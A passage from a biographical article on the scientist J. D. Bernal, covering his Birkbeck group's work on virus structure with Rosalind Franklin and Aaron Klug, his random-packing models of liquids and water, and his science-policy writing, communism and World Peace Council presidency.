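If neighbours touch, this is also their diameter, which Bernal gave as 340 Å. He put the molecular weight at about 10 million, some 250 times that of pepsin.

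Two lines could not prove that the cell was body-centred, because the two largest spacings in a simple cubic crystal have the same ratio, √2 to 1, as those in a body-centred one. Bernal and Fankuchen relied on the dodecahedral outward shape of the crystals. *Icosahedral virus structures and the protein data bank* quotes them as calling a body-centred cell "probable". As they recorded more reflections, the fit with any symmetrical model got worse, and they put the work aside.

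### Rosalind Franklin's group

Rosalind Franklin was a physical chemist who had learned X-ray methods in Paris by studying carbons. Williams recounts in *Why is Rosalind Franklin a hero in structural biology?* that she applied to Birkbeck without success in 1950. She went to King's College London to work on DNA instead, but was unhappy there and early in 1952 asked Bernal whether she could transfer. He agreed, but the arrangements took until March 1953.

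The National Library of Medicine's *Envisioning Viruses* credits Bernal with recommending tobacco mosaic virus (TMV) to Rosalind Franklin. By then James Watson had concluded, from his own photographs and the pre-war data, that the virus's protein units formed a helix. He had not located the RNA, which carries the virus's genes, but guessed that it ran lengthwise through the centre. Franklin had to test whether the protein units formed a helix and find the RNA.

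Rosalind Franklin worked in an attic that leaked in heavy rain. The X-ray tubes were in the basement, where water dripped from the pipes, and Aaron Klug remembered her sitting under an umbrella to set up a camera. Churchill Archives Centre's *Rosalind Franklin and her work on virus structures* quotes his account of the equipment. She adapted a Philips camera and used it with an X-ray tube that Ehrenberg and a colleague had developed at Birkbeck. Later she introduced a French tube that gave everyone trouble, including Bernal, who wrote to the manufacturers about it at length. Klug thought that much of the group's success came from the unconventional apparatus she introduced.

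Klug, a physicist who had grown up in South Africa, came to Birkbeck at the end of 1953 to work on ribonuclease. He met Franklin on the attic stairs and became interested in her photographs, in which rows of spots that should have been straight seemed to curve. In *Aaron Klug*, he explains that this happens when a helix does not repeat exactly after a whole number of turns, so that each row splits into parts at slightly different heights. By his own account, Klug joined Franklin's virus research, though Palmer writes that she joined his. John Finch and Kenneth Holmes followed in 1955. Don Caspar, an American biophysicist then based in Cambridge, also worked with them.

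Late in 1954 Franklin wrote up her finding that the virus particles were all the same length and their protein units all the same size. Pirie, who had supplied the virus, thought her conclusions hasty, but they were right. She defended them politely and published them, and he stopped sending her material. She learned to grow the virus herself and obtained other samples from laboratories in Germany and the United States.

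Franklin and Klug went on to show that the helix has 49 protein units in every three turns, or 16⅓ per turn, with each unit rotated about 22 degrees from the one before. Units therefore line up directly above one another only every three turns.

To find the RNA, the group compared the whole virus with rods made from its protein alone, which reassembles after the RNA is removed. They used the heavy-atom method to recover phases. Caspar found a hole down the middle of the rod, which ruled out a central core of RNA. Franklin's data showed that the RNA was a strand winding through the protein, about 40 Å (4 nanometres) from the axis. The review *Getting Hold of the Tobamovirus Particle* gives the distance as 40 nanometres, which must be a slip, because the rod is only about 18 nanometres across.

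Bernal supplied the subject, the rooms, some of the apparatus and much of the help with funding. He obtained a grant from the Agricultural Research Council that paid for two assistants, and wrote in support of further funding when the council became difficult. Franklin directed the research, prepared the specimens and took the photographs, and she and her colleagues interpreted them. Bernal described this division of work similarly. In his obituary of her in *The Times*, he called locating the RNA her greatest contribution, and elsewhere he ranked her photographs "among the most beautiful x-ray photographs of any substance ever taken".

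Franklin died in April 1958, aged 37. She had published 14 papers on viruses since 1955, according to *Rosalind Franklin and the double helix* in Physics Today, and Klug submitted three more. These papers are hard to reconcile with Palmer's complaint that Klug took the virus work to Cambridge before publishing any of it in Birkbeck's name. Franklin had won a three-year grant from the US National Institutes of Health, which kept the group going.

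The group had meanwhile returned to round viruses, using samples Bernal had left in the refrigerator. Slingsby and colleagues place this after Franklin's death, but Caspar probably took the crystals earlier, because he published a study of bushy stunt virus in 1956. He found signs that the particle had the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Such a shell has 60 identical positions, but the virus has 180 protein units. Caspar and Klug proposed in 1962 that the units flex slightly, so the same protein can fit three different surroundings. That year Klug, Finch and Holmes moved to the new Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. Klug won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1982 and said in his lecture that Franklin might have stood there before him had she lived.

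### Furberg, Booth and Kendrew

Birkbeck also contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA through a Norwegian student, Sven Furberg, whom Carlisle supervised at Bernal's direction. Furberg solved the structure of cytidine, a unit of RNA without its phosphate, and found that the base lies at right angles to the sugar ring. (Bernal wrote "cytosine" in his 1962 account, but that is only the flat base.) Watson and Crick noted the result in their paper on the double helix. Bernal called Furberg's finding "the essential clue" to a helical structure, which overstated his own laboratory's part, since Watson and Crick also depended on Franklin's measurements.

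Booth's computers handled the long sums needed to map the electron density of a crystal. Palmer remembers the computer section occupying a water tank about 60 feet long, left over from wartime firefighting. Booth also invented a faster way for machines to multiply, which many laptops still use. The number 30 is 11110 in binary, so to multiply by 30, a simple machine adds four shifted copies of the other number. Booth's method treats 30 as 32 − 2 and needs only one addition and one subtraction.

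In 2004 Booth claimed that Bernal had once brought him together with Franklin, Watson and Crick, and that the group had openly discussed a double helix before Watson and Crick published their model. The claim relies on his memory of a conversation half a century earlier.

Bernal's most productive recruitment was of John Kendrew, who joined Perutz's laboratory in Cambridge rather than his own. In Ceylon during the war, Bernal had convinced Kendrew that protein structure was central to biology, and he then directed him to Perutz. Kendrew worked out the structure of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and in 1960 became the first person to obtain a protein structure at high resolution.

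### Water

Bernal usually gave his ideas away, but he kept the study of liquids for himself. He became interested in water because living things are mostly made of it. In 1933, while still at Cambridge, he published a theory of its structure with the mathematical physicist R. H. Fowler.

They started from the shape of the water molecule. Its two hydrogen atoms carry positive charge, and the negative charge lies on the other side of the oxygen. Bernal argued that the charges point roughly towards the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Since opposite charges attract, each molecule should have about four neighbours, one near each corner. Silica forms similar arrangements, so he loosened the structures of two of its crystals, quartz and tridymite, until they reproduced the X-ray pattern of water.

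The model accounted for many properties of water and salt solutions, but Bernal later decided that it was wrong in principle because it treated a liquid as a damaged crystal. *Bernal and the structure of water* quotes him calling this "a delusive approach" that assumed more order than the liquid has. Such theories could give the right density but too low an entropy (a measure of disorder). The main alternative treated a liquid as a compressed gas and failed at realistic densities.

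### Ball bearings as a liquid

In the 1950s Bernal turned from water to simpler liquids, such as liquid argon, whose atoms behave almost like hard balls. He proposed that these liquids were "homogeneous, coherent and essentially irregular assemblages of molecules containing no crystalline regions". He presented the idea in *The Bakerian Lecture, 1962 The structure of liquids*, one of the Royal Society's prize lectures.

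Computers were still too slow to be much help, so his team built physical models. In one, Bernal joined balls with rods of different lengths so that they could not form a regular pattern. Others used thousands of steel ball bearings. According to a summary quoted in *Jammed Hard-Particle Packings* (2010), by 1972 experimenters had shaken ball bearings, settled them in oil, stuck them together with paint and kneaded them inside rubber balloons. In *Packing of Spheres* (1960), Bernal and Mason studied how many neighbours each ball had.

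The most useful measurement was the share of space the balls fill. In 1969 Scott and Kilgour poured ball bearings into a large container, vibrated it for a long time and corrected for the effect of its size. The balls filled 0.637 of the space. In the densest regular pile they fill π/√18, or about 0.740. A crystal of hard balls that became a random heap would therefore expand by about 16 per cent (0.740/0.637 ≈ 1.16). Real argon expands by about 14 per cent when it melts.

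Bernal and Finney (1967), in *Random close-packed hard-sphere model. II. Geometry of random packing of hard spheres*, divided the heap into cells, one for each ball, containing all the points nearer to that ball's centre than to any other ball's. They calculated the local density by dividing the volume of each ball by the volume of its cell, and found that it varied widely from place to place. They also confirmed Bernal's suspicion that most faces of the cells had five sides. No repeating crystal can have five-fold symmetry, and Bernal thought that five-fold arrangements might matter in liquids.

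The model gave roughly the right density, disorder and X-ray scattering for simple liquids, and in the late 1960s it also helped explain metal alloys that solidify without forming crystals. The theoretical physicist John Ziman later called the idea "the key to any qualitative or quantitative understanding of the physics of liquids".

Bernal's heap of balls has two serious weaknesses as a model of a liquid. The balls are stuck, whereas the atoms in a liquid keep moving and need more room. *Equivalence between random close packing in granular matter and freezing* (Radin, 2021) compares the heap, where balls fill 64% of the space, with a fluid of freely moving hard balls, which begins to freeze when they fill only about 49%. Bernal's heap is therefore closer to a glass than to a flowing liquid, which may be why it worked so well for the alloys.

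The other weakness is in the definition. *Jammed Hard-Particle Packings* argues that "random" and "close packed" conflict, because balls can pack more tightly when they are regularly ordered. Without an exact limit on how much order a random heap may contain, its maximum density is not well defined. *Estimating random close packing in polydisperse and bidisperse hard spheres* (2023) still treats this density as an open problem. Finney and Woodcock (2014) are more confident, and argue from computer experiments that the random state is reproducible and central to the theory of liquids. Finney had been Bernal's research assistant, but others can check the simulations.

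Bernal then returned to water. He kept the four neighbours that each molecule had in his 1933 model, but replaced the loosened crystal with an irregular network. This explains why water expands when it freezes and why it is densest a few degrees above freezing point. Later experiments have broadly supported the network, and some computer models of water still represent the molecule much as he described it in 1933.

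Near the end of Bernal's life, his group helped to discredit "polywater", a supposed new form of water that the respected Soviet chemist Boris Deryaguin had reported in fine glass tubes. In papers of 1969 and 1971, the Birkbeck group attributed it to surface effects and contamination. Deryaguin wrote to Bernal urging him to sack the team for incompetence, but a few years later he withdrew his claims in print.

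### Honours, illness and retirement

The Royal Society gave Bernal its Royal Medal in 1945 (Snow wrongly gives 1946). In 1951 he began campaigning to separate crystallography from physics at Birkbeck. He became professor of crystallography in 1963, but the college created the department later. Palmer dates it to 1964, while Slingsby and colleagues say the split was delayed until 1967. The later date is more convincing because Slingsby and colleagues distinguish the split from the creation of the chair.

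Bernal had his first stroke in the summer of 1963 (on an aircraft, according to Snow) and largely recovered. A second in late summer 1965 disabled him, though he went on lecturing and writing with difficulty. Slingsby and colleagues write that he retired in 1966, when the new laboratories opened, and that Carlisle succeeded him. According to AIM25, he held the chair until 1968. The earlier date fits his health and the handover to Carlisle. Later, a heart attack and another stroke left him almost unable to speak. He died on 15 September 1971.

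### Should he have won a Nobel Prize?

Paul Barnes, who joined Bernal's liquids group in 1968, makes the most ambitious case for Bernal in the articles by Slingsby and colleagues. He argues that Bernal could have shared Hodgkin's 1964 Nobel Prize and Perutz and Kendrew's 1962 prize. He also argues that Bernal could have won two more, which nobody received, for connecting the structure of crystals with their properties and for the work on liquids and water. Kendrew wrote to Bernal in 1962 that Bernal had "fathered" five Nobel Prizes that year. Caffrey includes Hodgkin and Klug among the five, but they won later, so Kendrew must have meant himself, Perutz, Crick, Watson and Maurice Wilkins.

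The case for giving Bernal a share of the 1962 chemistry prize is reasonable but not overwhelming. He had shown that protein crystals were worth photographing, foreseen how to find the phases and sent Kendrew to Perutz. But Perutz and Kendrew won for completed structures, and Bernal had not completed one. The case for sharing Hodgkin's prize is weaker. Bernal had visited her group about every six months during the war to discuss penicillin, but she won mainly for her own work on the structures of penicillin and vitamin B12.

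Snow's description of Bernal's temperament in *Bernal, John Desmond* suggests why he never won the prize, though Snow did not discuss the prize. He wrote that Bernal "started so many things, and stayed to finish only a few", and had little desire to perfect a piece of work and sign it. Snow believed Bernal could have solved the structure of the nucleic acids in the late 1940s if he had concentrated on it. Furberg's work makes this more plausible than it sounds, but Bernal would still have needed DNA photographs as good as Franklin's.

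Birkbeck faced other obstacles besides Bernal's temperament. *J. D. Bernal. The sage of science* (2008), a review of Andrew Brown's biography, suggests that Bernal's frequent absences, many of them for peace work, help explain why the great discoveries in biology came from Perutz's unit in Cambridge despite the promising range of research at Birkbeck. It also points to uncertain funding, university duties and the dreadful building. Perutz's unit had steady support from the Medical Research Council and could concentrate on research. Snow thought Bernal entirely free of envy, but Brown found signs that Bernal was well aware that other people had achieved the triumphs he had set in motion.

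## Science policy, communism and the peace movement

Bernal was writing for the public before he had photographed a protein. In his first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he forecast that people would live in space in hollow spheres about ten miles across, each with perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 inhabitants. Some would give up their bodies, and surgeons would keep their brains alive in cylinders, wired to machines and eventually to other brains. He gave this future, or something like it, "about an even chance". He cited an experiment on a dog to support the idea of an isolated brain, but most of the book was speculation. His daughter Jane Bernal (2001) recalled in *J.D. Bernal* that he used to call the book science fiction, though in a foreword dated 1968 he wrote that it held the seeds of many of his later ideas.

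### A communist among scientists

Bernal joined the Communist Party of Great Britain in 1923. His membership lapsed when he returned to Cambridge in 1927, and he seems to have renewed it in 1933. The record after that is unclear, but Jane Bernal, who worked through his papers, concluded that he probably held no party card from 1939 onwards. He still wrote for the party's newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, and sat on the editorial boards of two of its journals.

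She thought he had gone without a party card to make his international work easier. But she also passed on a family story about Harry Pollitt, who had stepped down as the party's general secretary in May 1956. In the story, Pollitt reminded Bernal late that year that he had asked for a card after the war and the party had not given him one. If the story is true, being without a card was not entirely Bernal's choice. Governments treated him as a communist either way. France tried to deport him from a scientific congress in Caen in 1955, and he later needed special permission to attend a friend's funeral there.

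Bernal's ideas about science and society took shape at a congress on the history of science in London in 1931. The Soviet Union sent a large delegation led by Nikolai Bukharin, one of the leaders of the Russian Revolution, and Bernal acted as his guide to the city. In the best-remembered paper, the physicist Boris Hessen argued that Newton's *Principia* grew out of the economic needs of a rising merchant class, whose shipping, mining and gunnery posed problems in mechanics. According to Helena Sheehan's encyclopedia entry *Bernal, J. D.*, Bernal was struck by the Soviet scientists' unity and sense of social purpose, and found their British colleagues philosophically undisciplined by comparison.

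In *Red Scientist*, Rose and Rose (2017) trace much of Bernal's later writing to Hessen and Bukharin. They found no public record of Bernal defending Bukharin when Stalin had Bukharin tried and executed in 1938.

From 1934 Bernal was active in the Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group. It began with petitions, marches and pickets of military bases, then turned to how civilians would survive air raids. Members tested the government's gas masks and its advice on protection against gas, and published their criticisms in 1937 as *The Protection of the Public from Aerial Attack*. Their public demonstrations were less careful than their experiments. Ritchie Calder, who took part in the campaign, later described how a volunteer would smoke a cigarette inside a mask from which the campaigners had removed the filters, so that the audience would see the smoke escape.

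Bernal also worked to build up a trade union for scientists, the Association of Scientific Workers, and chaired its executive in 1938–39. By then he was pressing the government to prepare science for war. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) credits him with a 1937 plan for reorganising and funding research, written for the Parliamentary Science Committee, and with an unsigned 1938 article in *Nature* that repeated the plan's demands. Officials at first rejected the plan.

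### The Social Function of Science

Bernal brought these concerns together in *The Social Function of Science*, published in January 1939. In the first half he described how science worked at the time, and in the second how it could work.

Bernal made the first detailed estimate of what Britain spent on research. According to Rose and Rose, his figure for 1936 was no more than 0.1 per cent of national output, compared with 0.6 per cent in the United States and more in the Soviet Union. Most researchers and lecturers earned between £150 and £450 a year. Scientists in industry and government had little contact with those in universities. Science lessons in schools dealt mainly with work done before 1810, though chemistry lessons briefly covered later work, towards the 1890s.

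An early review of the book listed more of his complaints. Universities had too few staff to teach well and do sound research. Scientists won promotion for the quantity of their papers rather than the quality, and subjects that fell between two sciences were neglected.

Bernal wanted spending on research to rise tenfold, to 1 per cent of national output, even under capitalism. He proposed research plans for the country and for each laboratory. A council including all the scientific staff and the technicians would run the laboratory in place of an all-powerful director, and assistants would be able to gain promotion more easily. Librarians and administrators would take over work that wasted researchers' time.

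Bernal had made a larger claim in an essay also titled *The Social Function of Science* (1938). He argued that hunger, most disease and war had once been unavoidable but now continued only because political and economic systems were out of date. In his view, capitalism had helped science at first by giving it practical uses, but it could not put science fully at the service of humanity because that required conscious control of all social life.

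The essay also contains his much-quoted remark that "science is communism". He meant that scientists already worked together willingly, built on one another's results, and took advice rather than orders. He offered this as a model for society.

Bernal's practical case for more funding has held up better than his political claim that capitalism was holding science back. Rose and Rose write that Britain had achieved the tenfold increase by the end of the war, and that developed countries were spending 2 to 3 per cent by the 1960s. This growth supported his case for funding, but most of those countries were capitalist, so it also counted against his political claim. Bernal acknowledged the growth in a later essay about the book. The Labour Party consulted him on science policy before the elections of 1959 and 1964, and wanted to use his ideas on planning but not his class politics.

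### Sending out papers from the centre

Bernal used to say that it was easier to complete a piece of research than to find out whether somebody had already done it. In the book he proposed replacing most journals with a central service. Scientists would send their papers to the service, which would distribute them individually to people working on the subject, so that they would no longer have to buy a whole journal for one article.

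After the war, Bernal campaigned unsuccessfully for a national institute of scientific information, as *Red information scientist* describes. He submitted a paper proposing a version of the distribution scheme to a 1948 Royal Society conference. *Professor Bernal's 'insidious and cavalier proposals'* (East, 1998) describes an extreme reaction from the national press and from the learned societies, which published many of the journals. Bernal withdrew the paper before the conference met.

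Bernal's opponents in the Society for Freedom in Science (1953) gave a different account in a pamphlet on the society's history. According to the pamphlet, the society's officers attacked the scheme in *Nature* and then in a letter to *The Times* on the conference's opening day, and members attended the conference, where the proposal won so little support that it was withdrawn. If East's order of events is right, the letter and the members came too late to make a difference. Bernal later took an interest in the Science Citation Index, which addressed the same problem by letting readers find the papers that had cited an earlier one.

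### The dispute over planning

John Baker, an Oxford zoologist, replied to the book in July 1939 with "Counterblast to Bernalism" in the *New Statesman*. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester who was turning to philosophy, replied in October. According to Logos' *Review of Andrew Brown, J. D. Bernal*, Polanyi accused Bernal of falling for Marxist propaganda that could only lead to the "merciless oppression of intellectual liberty".

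Polanyi developed the argument over the next two decades. He held that nobody can know in advance which line of research will lead to a discovery, so a planner has no sound basis for assigning problems. Scientists coordinate their work without a planner by reading what others have published and choosing their next steps accordingly, much as several people can work on one jigsaw puzzle. A central authority would replace their separate judgements with its own less informed one.

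In 1940 Baker wrote to 49 scientists proposing a society to defend this view, and the following year he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its principles. Members had to agree that knowledge has value apart from its uses, that universities should control their own appointments and research money, and that university scientists should be free to choose their own problems. The society did not object to universities advertising places in research teams, so long as joining a team did not become a usual condition of employment.

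Bernal answered Baker in the *New Statesman* within a week. He wrote that science needed freedom of thought at the bench and in the library, and that the purpose of planning was to create the conditions for it. He denied that planning meant telling scientists what to think or which methods to use.

This answered the cruder charge, made jokingly by one critic, probably Baker, that Bernal would forbid him to stain his specimens with gentian violet and make him use methylene blue. It did not settle who would decide which subjects received money, and a scientist who may think freely about a problem but cannot get funds to study it is not free in the sense Polanyi meant. But the society never explained how universities alone could have paid for research on the scale Bernal wanted.

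Bernal's own career gave some support to his critics' arguments. His biographer, Andrew Brown, points out that the advances in crystallography came from determined individuals and very small groups. When someone asked Bernal whether he ran his laboratory on communist lines, he replied that he had never got beyond feudalism, since his researchers worked half the time on the lord's land and half on their own. By 1965 he had come to favour hiring talented young scientists and letting them choose their own problems.

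### The peace posts

Bernal had belonged to several peace organisations in the 1930s. His part in the movement that became the World Peace Council began in August 1948, when he attended a congress of intellectuals in Wrocław, Poland. Afterwards he warned in the *New Statesman* that the United States was preparing a war for world domination. Early in 1949 the American government refused him a visa for a peace conference in New York.

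He was more involved in the next congress, held in Paris and Prague in April 1949. Cambridge University Library's *Peace, 1948*, a guide to his papers, lists him as a vice-chairman of the commission that prepared the congress. The delegates elected the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie as president and Bernal as a vice-president. At a second congress, in Warsaw in November 1950, the organisation became the World Peace Council.

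As vice-president, Bernal mainly made speeches, travelled and argued for disarmament. The organisation's best-known campaign was the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a petition to outlaw atomic weapons. The American government dismissed it as a "propaganda trick", a phrase quoted in the Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*. The petition did suit Soviet interests, because the United States then had far more atomic bombs. In Berlin in 1952 Bernal called for a broader agreement, in which every country would cut its armed forces and armaments by a third to a half. He also wanted a single system of international inspection.

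The Soviet Union awarded Bernal the Stalin Peace Prize in 1953, one of ten that year. He sat on the committee that made the awards. When he collected the prize in Moscow in September 1954, he asked to interview Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, who agreed at once. *The Times* and the *New York Times* printed summaries of the interview. He went on to China and India and was away for three months.

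In *World Without War* (1958) Bernal tried to show with figures that war and preparation for war wasted so much money and labour that without them the world could end hunger and poverty, especially once it had abundant energy. He still wanted a socialist world but did not expect it all at once, and thought that rich countries could pay for development elsewhere while capitalism and socialism competed peacefully.

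He also believed that food supply mattered more than population growth, and argued about it in print with the economist Joan Robinson, who said that anyone would think he was a Catholic. In 1959 he predicted that even an ideal contraceptive pill would not keep the world's population below 5 billion in 2000, when it was in fact about 6.1 billion. He later lost his optimism about politics, and wrote in a 1967 essay that he could see no hopeful solution and no logical need to offer one.

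Joliot-Curie died in August 1958, and Bernal succeeded him as president of the World Peace Council (WPC). Cambridge University Library dates the change to 1958, while Marx Memorial Library's *WPC Presidency and the Berlin Crisis* gives 1959 as the year he became president. He may have taken over the duties before he had the title. He had an office in London and a full-time assistant, and held the post until his health forced him to retire in 1965.

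Bernal spent much of his time in the job chairing meetings. At one in Moscow, probably in 1959, so many African delegates wanted to speak that the session would have lasted all night, and he persuaded them to choose one person to speak for the continent. He used to say his main role had been to stop people walking out. This became harder as the Soviet Union and China quarrelled. He admired the Chinese revolution, but when he had to choose, he sided with Moscow because he preferred its policy of peaceful coexistence with the West.

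### Who paid for the Council and who directed it

The Soviet Union oversaw and funded the World Peace Council. In 1949 the Cominform, the Soviet-led bureau of European communist parties, told its members to put the peace campaign at the centre of their work, and officials of the Soviet party's Central Committee supervised the Council. In 1989, long after Bernal's presidency, the Council acknowledged that about 90 per cent of its funds came from the Soviet Union. The exact share while he was president is uncertain.

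The Soviet Union controlled the Council but did not dictate every word of its resolutions. Jane Bernal describes most of them as the result of painful negotiation, and she warns that her father's public statements are a poor guide to what he thought.

On the largest questions, Bernal followed Soviet policy even when it contradicted his own campaign. He had spent years calling for all countries to stop nuclear testing, but when the Soviet Union resumed its tests in August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, he issued a statement blaming the West. He wrote that the tests were a consequence of the West's attempts to answer political proposals with "threats of force".

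Other peace campaigners avoided the Council. Organisers of a conference in Oxford in January 1963 invited Council observers, then withdrew the invitation when delegates from four countries threatened to stay away. Marx Memorial Library's *The Oxford International Peace Conference* mentions a memorandum in which Bernal expressed his displeasure. The groups at Oxford formed their own federation.

### Lysenko, Stalin and the British Association

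Bernal's loyalty damaged his reputation most in biology. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet plant breeder, claimed that a plant's surroundings could directly alter what it passed on to its offspring, and he rejected the genetics taught elsewhere. His evidence was thin and some was forged. The police arrested his leading opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in custody in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that he had Stalin's backing, and Soviet geneticists had to give in or face persecution.

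British communist scientists debated the Lysenko affair in 1949. J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist and party member, supported Lysenko as far as he could but said he would go no further without fuller data. Bernal went further, arguing that all earlier science carried the outlook of the capitalist society that had produced it and that only the Soviet Union could build a socialist science. He said that geneticists put too much weight on the gene, when heredity involved the whole organism. He credited Lysenko with seeing that the world consists of "processes not things".

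Jane Bernal calls Lysenko the one subject on which she cannot justify her father's views. She suggests that he did not expect Soviet scientists to falsify data, that the threat of famine made him too hopeful about a new agriculture, and that he was not a biologist. His lack of training in biology is a weak excuse, because communist geneticists in the same debates complained that Lysenko had published too few details. Rose and Rose note that Bernal gave Lysenko less prominence in each new edition of his *Science in History*, but never publicly revisited what he had said in 1948 and 1949. Meanwhile, his own laboratory was studying the structure of the genetic material whose role Lysenko denied.

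At a peace conference in Moscow in August 1949, Bernal reportedly said that the people directing science in capitalist countries hated peace and aimed only to destroy and torture. On 4 November the council of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which organised public meetings on science, decided not to re-elect him as a member. The newspaper report *Prof. Bernal Stood Down for Making Pro-Soviet Speech*, in Papers Past, gives the council's reason as the opinion he had expressed in Moscow. The physicist Sir Edward Appleton said publicly that there were two Professor Bernals, a brilliant scientist and "a fervid convert to an extreme political theory". The Royal Society, however, continued to appoint him to important committees.

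When Stalin died in 1953, Bernal wrote a tribute, "Stalin as a Scientist", calling Stalin "the greatest figure of contemporary history" and a great scientist. Snow thought Bernal could not imagine that the official Soviet account of the purges was false. Bernal was less trusting in private. He criticised the Soviet Union in a letter to the writer Ilya Ehrenburg, and pleaded with the Kremlin on behalf of friends there so often that Khrushchev is said to have asked him, "Who is it you want to get married this time?"

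### Was it worth doing?

Patrick Blackett, the physicist whose chair Bernal had taken at Birkbeck, knew as much about military affairs as Bernal did and thought the peace campaigns were a waste of Bernal's life. In Snow's account, Blackett argued that a major war was improbable anyway and that fringe campaigns could not change the odds by even 0.001 per cent. Bernal answered that anything that made war even slightly less likely must be worthwhile.

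Blackett and Bernal did not fully address each other's arguments. Blackett used the figure of 0.001 per cent to mean that the effect was too small to matter, but Bernal could have accepted it and still carried on. If a nuclear war would kill 300 million people, reducing its probability by 0.001 per cent, or one chance in 100,000, would save 3,000 lives on average, which many people would think worth devoting a career to.

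His answer assumed, though, that the campaigns helped the cause of peace. A movement that excused one side's weapons might have deepened the other side's distrust and made agreement harder, but nobody can measure the effect either way.

### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in November 1956, months after Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's crimes. Both events shook Bernal, and he quarrelled with Pollitt over the invasion in front of others. His papers show that he believed counter-revolution had been a real danger, but did not think everything the Soviet Union had done was justified.

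He did not say so as plainly in public. In 1957 he visited Hungary, met the philosopher György Lukács and wrote short reports for the *New Statesman* and *Tribune*. Jane Bernal thinks he meant to reassure readers on the left that the authorities had not arrested or killed leading intellectuals. That November a Hungarian court sent the writers Tibor Déry and Gyula Háy to prison.

Bernal reacted differently when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. He was severely disabled and on holiday in Dorset, in a flat without a telephone. The World Peace Council's leaders pressed him, through colleagues, to sign a statement supporting the invasion. He refused, and his daughter, then in her mid-teens, ran to the post office with a friend to send telegrams explaining why.

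Back in London, Bernal wrote an article attacking what he called the "stupid and illegal" movement of Soviet troops. He still thought the United States and West Germany threatened the socialist countries, but he rejected the Soviet argument that a peaceful change of government could justify an invasion. He wrote that a people might decide, after years of communist rule, that they preferred the old ways.

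Two drafts survive in Cambridge, but the article never appeared. Jane Bernal did not know whether he had become too ill to finish it or whether somebody around him had held it back to protect his reputation.
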